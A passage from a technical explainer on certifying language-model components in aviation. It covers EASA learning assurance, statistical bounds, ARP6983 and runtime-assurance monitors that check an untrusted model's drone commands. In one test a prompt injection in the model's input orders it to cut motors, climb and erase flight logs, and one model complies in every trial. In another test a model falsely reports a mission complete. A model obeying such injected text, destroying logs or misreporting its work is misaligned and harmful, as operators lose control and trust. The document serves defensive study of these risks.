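EASA's current rulemaking builds on its March 2024 concept paper, according to the terms of reference in EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*. The concept paper, Issue 02 of EASA's guidance for Level 1 and 2 machine learning, centres on learning assurance, the counterpart to development assurance for trained models. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025), from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), explains that a new framework is needed because the development of a trained model is driven by data, not by the requirements that the old framework relies on.

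Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V. They work down the left side from requirements to code, and up the right side through tests of larger and larger parts. EASA adds a second V, which makes a W. For a camera system that finds runways, the work would go roughly like this:

1. The engineers write requirements for the component and define its operational design domain (ODD), such as daylight approaches from five kilometres to 300 metres.
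2. They collect and label images from that domain, check their quality, and divide them into separate sets for training, validation and testing.
3. They choose the type of network, the training method and the measures of success.
4. They train several candidates and use the validation set to choose one.
5. They check the chosen network on the test set, including with noisy or unusual images. This is the middle peak of the W.
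6. They convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer, perhaps by rounding each weight from 32 bits to 8.
7. They check the converted network on that computer and then test it as part of the whole system.

The second V is necessary because step 6 changes the network. In a language model, rounding the weights can reverse the ranking of two tokens with nearly equal probabilities, so the test in step 5 doesn't fully apply to the version used in flight.

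EASA lets engineers group the trained model and the software that prepares its data into a unit called an AI constituent. The rest of the aircraft's design process treats this unit as an ordinary component with requirements and an assurance level, and the new methods apply only inside it.

### The operational design domain in place of traceability

Nobody can trace a network's output through its weights to a requirement, as engineers can with conventional code. EASA's substitute is to check whether the output came from within the declared domain, where the developers have collected suitable data and measured how well the network performs. mefby reports that the agency calls this check a "proxy" for traceability.

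Engineers can therefore check whether the data are complete and whether they are representative. Suppose they divide the runway camera's domain into ten ranges of distance, five of light, four of rain and twenty types of runway, which gives 4,000 combinations. The data are complete if every combination that can occur has enough images, and representative if each combination is as common in the data as in service. Images from one sunny airport are neither complete nor representative. A set with exactly ten images of each combination may be complete, but it isn't representative, because rare combinations, such as those with heavy rain at dusk, appear as often as common ones.

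The operational design domain (ODD) is weaker than the traceability it replaces. Traceability can reveal unrequested functions and unimplemented requirements, while the ODD shows only whether conditions were within the tested range. If the network misses a runway in clear weather at one kilometre, the engineers know that it should have worked, but not which part of the network to repair. They can add similar images, retrain and test again without being sure that they have removed the cause.

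EASA defines the concept of an ODD but gives developers no further guidance on how to apply it, so *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), also from DLR, proposes a method. Writing an ODD is harder for language, because an operator's wording has no units of measurement like those for distance or rainfall.

### Why generalisation bounds are too loose

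In Issue 02, EASA also asks for statistical evidence that a network generalises, meaning that it works as well on new inputs as on its training data. Applicants should provide quantifiable bounds on how much worse the network could do on new inputs, then verify those bounds on the test set.

A simple bound of this kind starts with one fixed model, m examples and the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality:

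P(true error − measured error ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2mt²)

This formula doesn't apply to training data, because training selected the weights for their good results on exactly those examples. One remedy is to require the bound to hold for every model that training could have produced. If there are M such models, the right-hand side becomes M times larger. Solving for t gives, with confidence 1 − δ,

true error ≤ measured error + √((ln M + ln(1/δ)) / (2m))

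A network with N weights of b bits each has at most 2^(bN) versions, so ln M is about 0.69 · b · N. The table shows how many examples it takes to bring the added term down to one percentage point at 95% confidence:

| Network | Weights | Bits per weight | Training examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ACAS Xu collision-avoidance network | 13,000 | 32 | 1.4 billion |
| A small runway detector | 1 million | 8 | 28 billion |
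| A small language model | 3 billion | 16 | 170 trillion |

With a million examples, the upper bound on the language model's error rate would be its measured error plus 12,900 percentage points. An error rate cannot exceed 100%, so this bound, though correct, is of no practical use.

The same inequality gives a good bound when the test set played no part in training, because there is then only one model to consider and M is 1. About 15,000 test examples are enough for each network in the table, however many weights it has.

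Researchers have found much tighter bounds from training data, including some for language models, by showing that a network still works when heavily compressed. A compressed network can be described in fewer bits, which leaves fewer possible models for the bound to cover. But the bounds for language models limit errors in predicting the next token of ordinary text, so they don't provide the limit on wrong commands that a pilot needs.

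The Machine Learning Application Approval project (MLEAP) looked for concrete means of compliance with EASA's learning assurance objectives, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, EASA's notice on the project's final report. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis worked on it for two years. They produced methods and tools for judging generalisation, the completeness and representativeness of data, and robustness. These tasks depend on one another. A test-set bound applies in service only if the images or instructions in the test set resemble those the system will meet, so someone has to show that they do.

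### An early statistical argument for landing by camera

Durand and colleagues relied on such tests in 2023 when they argued for accepting measured performance. Their statistical check doesn't examine the network's internals, so it works with any type of network.

The developers would need about 30,000 independent approaches without a failure to show, at 95% confidence, that their runway detector fails no more than once in 10,000 approaches. Extra images of the same approach would not count as independent.

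The average can also hide a dangerous condition. If 1% of approaches take place at dusk in the rain, the detector could fail on one in a hundred of those and still meet the limit. To show that it meets the limit in each of twenty conditions, the developers would need about 600,000 approaches. The ODD supplies the list of conditions to test.

Much of this argument would also apply to a language model with repeatable output. The main difference is how the correct answer is determined. A runway's position is known from surveys, so a program can calculate where it should appear in each image. For a request like "take us somewhere quieter to land", people would first have to agree on which airports count as quieter.

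### What the proposed rules cover

EASA published its first proposed rules for AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 in response to the EU's AI Act. EASA expects the rules to maintain the current level of safety. They cover Levels 1 and 2, and systems trained by supervised learning (from labelled examples) or unsupervised learning (from unlabelled data). Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that EASA will later extend the framework to reinforcement learning, knowledge-based systems and generative AI. The proposal therefore gives a company no agreed way to show that a language model complies.

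Generative AI is left out but not forbidden. EASA can set special conditions for a product with new features that the existing rules don't address. The first company to ask for such conditions would have to negotiate them and bear the cost of working out what counts as enough evidence.

EASA told Halldale that, for the systems it does cover, it would limit criticality at first and allow no learning in service. Developers would have to train offline and introduce each new version through a documented change. They would also have to keep their data sets independent, trace where the data came from, and monitor performance after approval.

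The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots, wants tighter limits. In the same article, it cautions against rules that could be read as giving AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical settings. It warns that a model may invent an answer without telling the user, and it considers systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or track how they reach a decision. By that standard, a language model would fail at any level that involves safety, however well it did in tests. EASA's approach is more permissive, because evidence about data and performance can partly make up for what people can't learn from inspecting the weights.

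None of this is binding yet. The comment period on the proposal closed in March 2026, and in September Ryan reported that EASA had not yet issued its responses. A second proposal will connect the general requirements to the existing rules for each area of aviation.

Tools used on the ground may be easier to approve. EASA told the conference that a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. Checking the citations given by the document assistant that Immordino and colleagues built doesn't fully verify its output, because the search may have missed relevant rules. If an engineer relies on the assistant's answers being complete, the tool should meet a standard that fits the risk.

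At EASA's 2025 conference on AI, Lufthansa presented a troubleshooting assistant built on a language model, and Boeing presented a system that taxis an aircraft automatically. EASA (2025) describes both as case studies under innovation partnership contracts, which let companies explore a design with the agency but do not count as approval.

### The 2026 draft and credit for safety benefits

The proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, from June 2026, goes further than the proposed rules. According to EASA (2026), it adds reinforcement learning, Level 3, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge. The consultation ran until 12 August.

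According to mefby, the draft also applies to large language models. It allows off-the-shelf models, including language models, under strict limits on criticality and with careful evaluation of their performance. It excludes artificial general intelligence, which EASA considers impossible to certify at present, and covers only systems built for specific jobs in defined contexts. A language model can do many jobs, so an applicant would have to present the finished system as built for a specific one. A command interpreter that can produce only autopilot commands from a fixed list fits that description better than a cockpit chatbot.

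The draft states that it is not yet definitive or detailed guidance. It gives companies an idea of what EASA may ask for, but they can't rely on it to obtain an approval.

The draft's most unusual idea is to give credit for a net safety benefit, since certification normally considers only what happens when a system goes wrong. Mefby reports that an applicant who shows that an AI system makes operations safer overall could have the system's required assurance level lowered by one step. The reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions or take the level below a set minimum, and a dedicated EASA board would decide each case.

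This makes sense because rules that count only the accidents an adviser causes could keep out of the cockpit one that prevents ten runway overruns for each one it causes, leaving passengers worse off. But an average benefit is hard to prove for rare accidents. Showing with 95% confidence that an accident rate is below one in ten million flight hours takes 30 million hours without an accident. Applicants would have to measure more common events, such as unstable approaches, and then justify the link between those events and accidents.

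The draft would also allow "shadow operations", in which a system collects data in service. If the system is meant to advise the crew, engineers could record what it would have recommended and compare this with what the crew did. The comparison would show how often the two differed, but not how often the crew would have followed bad advice.

Lowering the level also reduces the effort developers spend on finding errors, and a system's benefits don't make those errors less likely. A model that helps in a hundred ordinary diversions may still make a systematic mistake during an engine fire. The proposal's exclusion of the worst failure conditions is therefore important.

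### The unfinished industry standard

Developers also need a detailed standard to follow, as they have in DO-178C for conventional software. SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe have been working on one since 2019, which will be named both ARP6983 and ED-324. According to their slides on the draft, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first edition covers only supervised learning with weights that don't change in service. It applies to crewed and uncrewed aircraft, but applicants can't use it for anything above DAL C, the level that normally corresponds to a major failure condition.

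A language model fits this scope poorly. Its first training stage resembles supervised learning, since the next token in the text serves as the label. But developers usually then train it with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model to make higher-scoring answers more likely. The committee plans to cover reinforcement learning in a later edition. A company could use a model trained without reinforcement learning, though such models are usually worse at following instructions.

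The draft treats safety in machine learning as a matter of performance, in which engineers set a threshold that the model has to reach. It also states that a deployed model "is either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. These statements are consistent if "correct" means that the model meets its requirement. A detector that misses one sign in a hundred can be correct if its requirement allows it to miss two. The authority therefore has to examine closely how the applicant derived the allowed miss rate.

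The committee received about 1,800 comments in its first SAE ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, now with a target of 31 December 2026. The working group expects supporting information and an analysis of the gaps for reinforcement learning in mid-2027. The standard's first edition won't cover human factors or information security, which matter a great deal for a model that talks to a crew and reads outside text.

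In the United States, the FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance distinguishes learned systems, whose weights stay fixed in service, from learning systems, which continue to change. It favours introducing AI gradually, starting with low-risk uses, and the FAA plans to rely on industry standards. In August 2025, the committee presented its draft at an FAA technical meeting. Until the FAA accepts a standard, an applicant has to agree on a method with the agency for each project. The roadmap also warns against describing AI as if it were a person, so it gives little support to licensing a model like a pilot.

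The first approvals of learned components will probably be for tasks much narrower than language. Dubois reported in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* that the first might be a system that warns pilots of a possible runway overrun, followed by one that detects other aircraft, both within twelve months. EASA's September 2026 conference paper lists research, draft guidance and the proposed rules among the agency's recent work, but no approved product. Both of Dubois's examples have answers that engineers can measure, such as whether an aircraft stops before the end of the runway.

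### Taking a language model through the objectives

Suppose a company wants to install a downloaded model with three billion weights in a light aircraft. The pilot says, "Take us up to four thousand," and the model selects one of the autopilot's commands. The autopilot acts only after the pilot confirms the command on a screen. The company classifies a wrong command as a major failure condition, so the system needs DAL C.

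**Data provenance.** The company can document the aviation examples it uses to adapt the model to this job, including who recorded and who labelled each one, but it can't do the same for the text used in the original training. Most developers publish the weights but not the data. Even with complete access, the data would be hard to review. If the model learned from ten trillion tokens, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 280,000 years of full-time work to read them.

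A review of the training data would also not meet the objective of showing that the data represent the operating domain, because recipes and film reviews don't represent autopilot requests, however accurate they are. The company can best make up for this with a large, carefully built test set. It should write or record the test instructions after the model's training ended. Otherwise some may have been in the training text, and the test would not be independent.

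EASA's Issue 02 has separate objectives for ready-made models. The applicant has to assess whether the model suits the new use, check its functions against the requirements, and prepare to deactivate the ones it doesn't need. An unneeded function such as recipe writing can't be removed from the weights without risking damage to other abilities, but the applicant can restrict the output to tokens that form a valid autopilot command. The unneeded functions then can't produce any text of their own, but they remain in the weights and could still influence which valid command the model selects, so it is an open question whether EASA would accept this as deactivation.

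**Requirements.** For this job, the company can write a testable requirement that the model must select the command the pilot intended for at least 99.9% of instructions from the declared domain. Testing about 3,000 independent instructions without an error would support this at 95% confidence. The requirement suits the draft standard's emphasis on performance.

But the system must also meet its safety target. At six instructions an hour and one error per thousand instructions, the model gives a wrong command about every 170 hours. A major failure condition may occur no more than once in 100,000 hours. The pilot would have to catch all but about one in 600 wrong commands, and the company would need evidence from realistic trials that pilots do so. EASA notes in its conference paper that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough.

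The company couldn't write such a requirement for an adviser that discusses any problem the crew brings up, because there is no fixed list of correct answers.

The company can probably meet the repeatability objective by setting the temperature to zero and fixing the order in which the processor adds numbers. Only one request runs at a time on board, so other users' traffic can't affect the rounding the way it does on a provider's server. An investigator could then reproduce any answer exactly from a recording of the input. Repeatability also makes it easier to compare the original network with the converted one from step 6 of the W.

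**Configuration control** is also achievable for a downloaded model. The company stores the weights, the program that divides text into tokens, the system prompt and all the settings under one version number. A checksum, a short code calculated from the files, can reveal a change of even one bit.

Memory is a less obvious problem. Some assistants keep notes about a user and add them to later prompts. The weights stay fixed, but the model's answers change as the notes grow, so a system may behave differently in June than it did when it passed its test in January. A regulator that allows no learning in service would find this hard to distinguish from learning. A company can avoid the problem by erasing the notes after each flight or each command.

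**Timing.** To produce each token, the processor has to read nearly all the weights from memory. Suppose the aircraft's computer reads 50 gigabytes a second and the company stores each weight in one byte:

| Weights in the model | Time per token | Command of 20 tokens | Written reasoning of 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 0.06 s | 1.2 s | 5 minutes |
| 8 billion | 0.16 s | 3.2 s | 13 minutes |
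| 70 billion | 1.4 s | 28 s | About 2 hours |

Processing the prompt adds time. A wait of one or two seconds is acceptable for an altitude change that the pilot then confirms, but not for avoiding another aircraft. The table also shows why the company can't simply install a leading model. The strongest models are far larger and often write long chains of reasoning before they answer.

Language models have one advantage in meeting timing requirements. The time per token varies little because the network performs nearly the same arithmetic for each one, whatever the text means. If a company limits the length of the prompt and the answer, it can calculate the longest time a response could take. It still has to allow for delays from other programs using the same memory, and to find a processor whose maker will supply the documents that certification requires.

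**Explainability.** EASA distinguishes the explanation a pilot needs during a flight from the one that engineers and investigators need. For the pilot, the screen could show "Climb to 4,000 feet above sea level" next to the words the system heard. This is enough to catch many mistakes without relying on the model to explain its choice. The company could also have the model generate an explanation, but it could be as poorly supported as the reasons Mythos 5 gave in the UK AI Security Institute's tests. If the explanation is fluent, it could also make a pilot more likely to accept a wrong command.

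Engineers can learn more about a failure by replaying it with one word removed at a time to see which removal changes the command. If "four thousand" becomes 14,000 only when the pilot says "to" before it, they have found the trigger and can add similar cases to the test. They still don't know how the weights produce the error, or how many other phrases cause it.

After approval, the company would have to monitor how well the system performs. Each command a pilot rejects flags a possible failure without extra work. Wrong commands that pilots confirm reach the autopilot without being flagged. To find them, the company would have to compare recordings of what pilots said with what the aircraft did, which requires the pilots' consent. The ECA, quoted by Halldale, wants collective agreements before anyone uses pilots' data in this way.

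## Checking a language model's commands with a verified monitor

A pilot who has to confirm every command will still let some wrong ones through. To guard against these, engineers can use runtime assurance, in which a program between the language model and the autopilot checks each command against fixed rules. If a command breaks a rule, the program blocks it or hands control to a simpler controller. The checking program can be short enough to certify by the usual methods, so developers try to show that the model's dangerous mistakes can't reach the aircraft, without establishing how often the model makes them.

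### From Simplex to ASTM F3269

In the paper *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the idea to the Simplex architecture, which Seto and colleagues proposed for control systems in 1998. Lui Sha described it in an aerospace setting in 2001 as "using simplicity to control complexity". A high-performance controller that nobody can fully verify flies the aircraft, and a simple, well-verified controller takes over if needed, while it can still rescue the aircraft. ASTM International, a standards body, published its first standard on the method in 2017.

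The current edition is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), numbered F3269. It divides the system into these parts:

| Part | Task | In a drone flown by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Does the main job, without the usual assurance | The language model |
| Input manager | Checks that data are valid and consistent | Compares satellite position with other sensors |
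| Safety monitor | Detects that the aircraft is heading for an unsafe state | Checks each waypoint and the flight itself |
| Switch | Passes on exactly one source of commands | Selects the model or the fallback |
| Recovery function | Keeps the aircraft safe after a switch | Brakes, hovers, returns or lands |

ASTM wrote the standard for unmanned aircraft but allows for its use on crewed ones. The standard's first worked example is a system that the US Air Force has installed on F-16 fighters to keep them from flying into the ground. The pilot is the unassured function in this example, and when impact is imminent, the system takes control, pulls the aircraft away from the terrain and hands control back.

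Engineers disagree about how much they have to verify in advance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one school that requires extensive verification of the fallback controller, the monitor and the switching logic. Another school assumes nothing about the fallback. Its software repeatedly calculates a safe trajectory during the flight, and the aircraft can always revert to the latest one. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proved that such checks during operation can replace an earlier proof of the fallback. In one of its case studies, groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions, even though the networks occasionally produced unsafe commands.

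### One command, step by step

Suppose a drone is hovering at 40 metres with 46% of its battery left, and the operator types, "Have a look at the mast on the north side." The language model proposes a waypoint 180 metres to the north, at a height of 60 metres and a speed of 8 metres per second. The monitor receives only this waypoint and speed. It first confirms that the command has the right format, that every number is a real number and that the height is measured from the ground. It then applies four rules:

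| Check | Rule | This command | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geofence | The whole path stays at least 20 m inside the boundary | Closest point is 40 m inside | Pass |
| Altitude | At most 115 m, which leaves 5 m for sensor error below the 120 m limit | 60 m | Pass |
| Energy | On arrival, enough charge to return and land with 20% left | 40% left, 27% needed | Pass |
| Separation | At least 150 m from the predicted path of other aircraft | 90 m, in 12 seconds | Fail |

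The 20-metre margin covers the drone's stopping distance, position error and wind. At 8 metres per second, the drone travels 4 metres during a half-second reaction time and another 8 metres while braking at 4 metres per second squared. Position error adds 5 metres and wind adds 3.

The monitor rejects the waypoint and reports the broken rule to the model. The drone is hovering clear of the other aircraft's path, so the fallback is to keep hovering. Half a minute later, after the other aircraft has passed, the model proposes the same waypoint again and the switch forwards it. The monitor repeats its checks several times a second during the flight, because a new aircraft may appear or a headwind may drain the battery. If a check fails, the fallback controller takes over.

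The rules work only if the monitor preserves an invariant, a condition that holds at every moment. Let S be the set of safe states, such as positions inside the fence and below the ceiling. Let R be the states from which the fallback can keep the aircraft in S until it has landed. The invariant is:

the state of the aircraft is always in R

The monitor accepts a command only if every state the aircraft could reach before the next check is also in R. The aircraft starts in R and each accepted command keeps it there, so after a rejection the fallback starts from a state it can handle. This argument does not depend on how the language model behaves, so it holds even if an attacker writes the commands.

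R is smaller than S. A drone 20 metres from the fence and approaching it at 16 metres per second is still inside, but it needs 32 metres to stop. ASTM therefore distinguishes the predefined bounds, which the aircraft must never cross, from an earlier trigger threshold at which the monitor must act.

### How many unsafe commands a monitor may miss

Suppose a language model commands a crewed aircraft, one command in 1,000 is unsafe, and any unsafe command that gets through causes a catastrophe. At 60 commands an hour, the model issues 0.06 unsafe commands an hour. To stay within 1e-9 catastrophes per hour, the monitor may miss at most this share of them:

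1e-9 / 0.06 ≈ 1.7e-8, or one in 60 million

A test could show this at 95% confidence only if the monitor caught 180 million unsafe commands without a miss. Testing the model alone would take 180 billion decisions, a thousand times as many. Testers can also feed the commands straight into the monitor. The checks in Ramos Silva and Burke's drone server take a median of 0.12 milliseconds, and at that speed the test would last six hours. The commands would still have to resemble the unsafe ones that the model produces. A proof avoids this problem and is easy when it covers only a few numerical comparisons.

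The allowed share depends on how often the model misbehaves:

| Unsafe commands | Per hour, at 60 commands an hour | Share the monitor may miss |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.00006 | 1.7e-5 |
| One in 1,000 | 0.06 | 1.7e-8 |
| All of them | 60 | 1.7e-11 |

The last row describes a model that has misread its briefing or is following an attacker's instructions.

Catching an unsafe command helps only if the fallback then works. The fallback also has to work after every needless intervention. If u is the number of unsafe commands an hour, n the number of needless interventions, m the share of unsafe commands that the monitor misses and f the probability that the fallback fails, then

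u · m + (u · (1 − m) + n) · f ≤ 1e-9

Suppose the monitor catches every bad command but wrongly rejects one good command in 100, and each rejection starts a fallback manoeuvre. Then n is about 0.6, and the fallback may fail only once in about 660 million uses. Most of those uses come from false alarms, which are ten times as common as correct rejections.

Hardware failures can also use up the allowance. If the monitor's computer fails silently once in 100,000 hours and the crew tests it before each one-hour flight, it is out of order five millionths of the time on average, which is 300 times the allowed share of misses. Designers can set up the switch to pass a command only when the monitor actively approves it. A monitor that stops responding then blocks every command, and the aircraft goes to its fallback.

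### The assurance level that the model still needs

The calculation covers failures with a known rate. For design errors, the rules for large aeroplanes use development assurance levels, and a monitor only partly lowers the level required of the model. Engineers first identify the functions or components whose misbehaviour leads to the failure condition. *Assignment of Design Assurance Levels* (2008), a set of slides from an FAA software conference, calls this group a functional failure set. Here the set contains the model, which issues an unsafe command, and the monitor, which lets it through.

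If the members are independent, ARP4754 gives the applicant a choice of two assignments. These are the ones for the two worst classes, as the 2010 edition set them out:

| Combined failure | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | One member at A, the others at C or higher | Two members at B, the others at C or higher |
| Hazardous | One member at B, the others at D or higher | Two members at C, the others at D or higher |

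A member needs a higher level than the table gives if its errors alone could do more harm. The current edition, ARP4754B, dates from 2023. Its companion standard, ARP4761A, gained an appendix on assigning levels the same year, according to Jama Software's *ARP4761A Safety Assessment Structure*.

A language model therefore needs level C when the model and monitor failing together would be catastrophic, even if the monitor is a perfect level A one. Level C includes objectives on traceability and coverage, which mean little when applied to a model's weights. Ramos Silva and Burke report that EASA's draft guidance from June 2026 admits a large general-purpose model only up to level D, one level below C, and only where the model contributes to no hazard worse than a slight degradation.

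ASTM's standard assigns no level to the complex function. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that the monitor, switch and fallback instead need the level the complex function would have needed, which is A if its failure could be catastrophic. An applicant could try to reconcile the two approaches by assuming every command from the model is unsafe. The monitor is then the only member of the set that matters, and its allowed share of misses falls to 1.7e-11, but a proved comparison of two numbers can meet that as easily as 1.7e-8. The separate rule against single failures would then require at least two independent monitoring channels, since one broken monitor would be enough to cause a catastrophe. The authority would also have to agree that the monitor's rules cover every way a command could lead to a catastrophe.

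One practical advantage of this approach for language models would be easier upgrades. Companies replace the models every few months, and ASTM wants developers to be able to upgrade the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval.

### Tests on drones flown by language models

Ramos Silva and Burke treat the model's commands as untrusted. Their server runs every command through a fixed sequence of checks, including altitude and speed limits and a geofence. If an internal error occurs in the checks, the server blocks the command.

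In a test of the geofence, eleven models received an order to fly to a point 50 kilometres away, five times on each of two simulated autopilots. The models declined in 48 of the 110 trials. In the other 62 they issued the command, and the server rejected it every time. On an older server without a geofence, the aircraft left the permitted zone in 9 of 30 trials.

With 62 refusals and no misses, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is 4.7%. Even that bound is optimistic, because the trials all used much the same command, and a deterministic check that refuses a command once will refuse it again. The test shows that the geofence was switched on and in the right place. Showing more than that would require a proof, and Ramos Silva and Burke haven't formally verified their checks. The fence has no vertical dimension, and a command from another program connected to the drone bypasses it. Their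 own testing also found a defect in the altitude check that could have hidden a breach of the fence. For the most part, the server refuses commands but doesn't take control of the aircraft, so it lacks the recovery function that ASTM requires.

In another mission, the model's input contained a hidden instruction to cut the motors, climb to 5,000 metres and erase the flight logs. The server refused the climb whenever a model commanded it. Before dangerous actions such as cutting the motors, it sent an "are you sure?" prompt with a one-time code that the model had to return. The server rejected every forged code. But Grok 4.20 with its reasoning turned off returned the genuine code and cut the motors in all ten trials, with the aircraft disarmed on the ground. With reasoning turned on, it refused every time. The confirmation step failed because it relied on the model, which the attacker had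 already misled. Ramos Silva and Burke recommend a button for the operator, on a channel that the model can neither read nor write, but they haven't built one.

Rejecting commands did little harm to the missions. Among routine flights in which the server rejected at least one command, 10 of 12 succeeded on one autopilot and 12 of 15 on the other.

The company SAIF Autonomy flew a small drone with a separate runtime assurance module. *Safe Experimentation with LLM-Controlled UAVs* (Harris, 2025), by the company's co-founder, describes four scenarios. In one, a language model controlled a search, and the module prevented any violation of the restrictions. In another, the module predicted a conflict with a non-cooperative aircraft, steered the drone east and then let it finish its mission. In a narrow air corridor, the module made many small corrections to the drone's path. Harris doesn't report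 the number of trials or any failure rates, so the results show only that the arrangement can work.

The project's main product is a list of requirements. The model must write its commands in a formal language and handle refused commands. The module must decide within a fixed time, log every intervention with its reason, and avoid switching rapidly back and forth. Developers must also prove that each recovery action brings the drone to a safe state for the specific violation that triggers it, because a climb that avoids a hill may lead into another aircraft.

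### Commands that are safe but wrong

The monitor reduces the rate of fence violations and collisions but not the rate of misunderstandings. In the example above, a flight to the wrong mast would pass all four checks. The drone would photograph a sound mast while the cracked one stayed in service. In a crewed aircraft, a model could divert a flight carrying a passenger who is having a heart attack to an airport with a long runway but no hospital nearby.

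Such errors are common in tests. When Ramos Silva and Burke asked models to use a map service to find the nearest hospital, fly there and return, 14 of 51 flights failed. In another failed flight, the model declared the mission complete while reporting that the aircraft was 1,209 metres from the launch point. No aircraft left its permitted zone in any of the tests on their server.

Designers could give the monitor better rules. The company could take the coordinates of the right mast from the customer's order and load a small permitted zone around them before the flight. A waypoint at the wrong mast would then break a rule. Each rule about the purpose of the flight lets the monitor catch more mistakes but leaves less for the model to decide. This approach works well when someone can write down the right answer in advance, but then the drone may not need a language model. In Ramos Silva and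 Burke's tests, a fixed script passed all eight missions it flew on one autopilot, faster than the models and with exact timing. They conclude that a script is the better controller for a task that people can define beforehand.

For the remaining cases, designers rely on the operator, who can confirm the site on a map before the drone moves.

### Missing hazards, missing fallbacks and false alarms

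A monitor also misses physical dangers that its rules don't cover, such as a new crane inside the fence, and it can approve an unsafe command if its data are wrong. If a false satellite signal shifts the measured position by 50 metres, every check can pass while the drone is outside the fence. ASTM's input manager compares sensor readings with one another and with the aircraft's known behaviour, which catches a sudden jump more easily than a slow drift. Designers can also add monitors for new hazards, such as one that uses a laser sensor to detect obstacles. When there is more than one monitor, ASTM requires an arbitrator, because one may command a climb while another commands a descent.

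In some states no fallback is safe. A multicopter can stop and hover, but an airliner has to keep moving, and soon after take-off it may have neither the height to turn back nor a clear field ahead. ASTM defines the system's coverage as the operating points where both of these are available:

coverage = (points where a recovery function works) ∩ (points where a monitor detects the problem)

The standard forbids use outside this set. If the aircraft leaves it anyway and the recovery function can't hold it within the bounds, ASTM counts this as a failure of the whole system. Designers restrict the flight to prevent this. Airlines do the same when they plan ocean crossings with twin-engine aircraft, which have to stay within a specified flying time of a suitable airport. A drone operator could plan every route so that an empty landing site is always within reach. Over a dense city there may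 be no such route, in which case the monitor should prevent takeoff.

Larger safety margins reduce the number of misses but cause more needless interventions. With the 20-metre margin from the example, a drone can't enter a corridor 40 metres wide. In a crewed aircraft, an unnecessary abrupt manoeuvre can injure people who aren't wearing seat belts. People will also be tempted to switch off a monitor that interrupts every other flight. ASTM tells designers to set an acceptable false alarm rate in the specification and to prevent rapid switching. Designers can also slow the drone near a boundary, which shortens its braking and reaction distances and so reduces the margin it needs. At 4 metres per second, the braking distance falls from 8 metres to 2 and the reaction distance from 4 metres to 2, so the margin shrinks to 12 metres.

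### A second model as the checker

A list of rules cannot determine whether a waypoint matches what the operator meant, so many developers would use a second language model to check. The benefit depends on the two models making independent errors.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the classic test of this assumption. Working separately from one specification, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran a million more tests and compared every result with that of a thoroughly tested reference program.

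Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of tests. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if failures had been independent. In two tests, eight programs failed at once. In one of the worst pairs, program 8, from the University of Virginia, failed 323 times, and program 20, from the University of California at Irvine, failed in all of those tests. If their failures had been independent, they would probably not have shared even one. If engineers had used program 20 to check program 8, the checker would have been wrong every time program 8 was wrong, although comparing their answers could still have raised an alarm when the two gave different wrong answers.

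The students hadn't copied from each other. Four of them compared the cosines of angles where they should have compared the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding. Several overlooked that three points can lie on a line in more than one order. About half of all the faults occurred in two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder, so different people make mistakes in the same places. They caution that their result comes from one small program and doesn't make multiple versions useless. In a follow-up, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how teams develop software would do little to reduce shared faults.

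In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, using the original specification and varying the agent, the language model and the programming language. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. In the million tests that followed, two or more of these programs failed together 429 times, against 115 expected. Many of the shared failures came from parts of the specification that were ambiguous or especially hard. Majority voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68% of the possible trios never failed. That gain is useful for ordinary software, but the average would have fallen below one if the failures had been independent.

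These experiments concern programs that models or people write, while a checking model has to judge sentences. The evidence for that task is similar. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' errors are more alike when the models are more accurate or come from the same developer. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of judging model. Better models make fewer mistakes, but they may have a larger proportion of those mistakes in common. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that agreement between two models doesn't show whether both are right or both have made the same mistake.

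A drone company would therefore have to measure how often the checker approves instructions that the planner has misunderstood. If the checker approves a third of them, one instruction in 3,000 is still misunderstood and let through, so the second model has improved safety only threefold. Under the draft EASA guidance that Ramos Silva and Burke describe, oversight of the most autonomous systems should be independent of the AI in both function and technology, so a second language model would hardly qualify.

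### Layered contracts

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) argues that no single check can make an agent safe, because the necessary information arrives at different times. It proposes three layers of checks and illustrates them with a care robot told to visit three rooms. Before the robot moves, a user layer compares its plan with the caregiver's request and the house rules. An operational layer then uses sensor data to decide whether the robot may act in the present conditions, and blocks the visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way. While the robot moves, a functional layer limits its speed and force and prevents collisions.

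Each layer has a contract: if its assumption holds, its guarantee holds with a certain probability. The guarantee of one layer supplies the assumption of the next. If the probabilities are p_U, p_O and p_F, then

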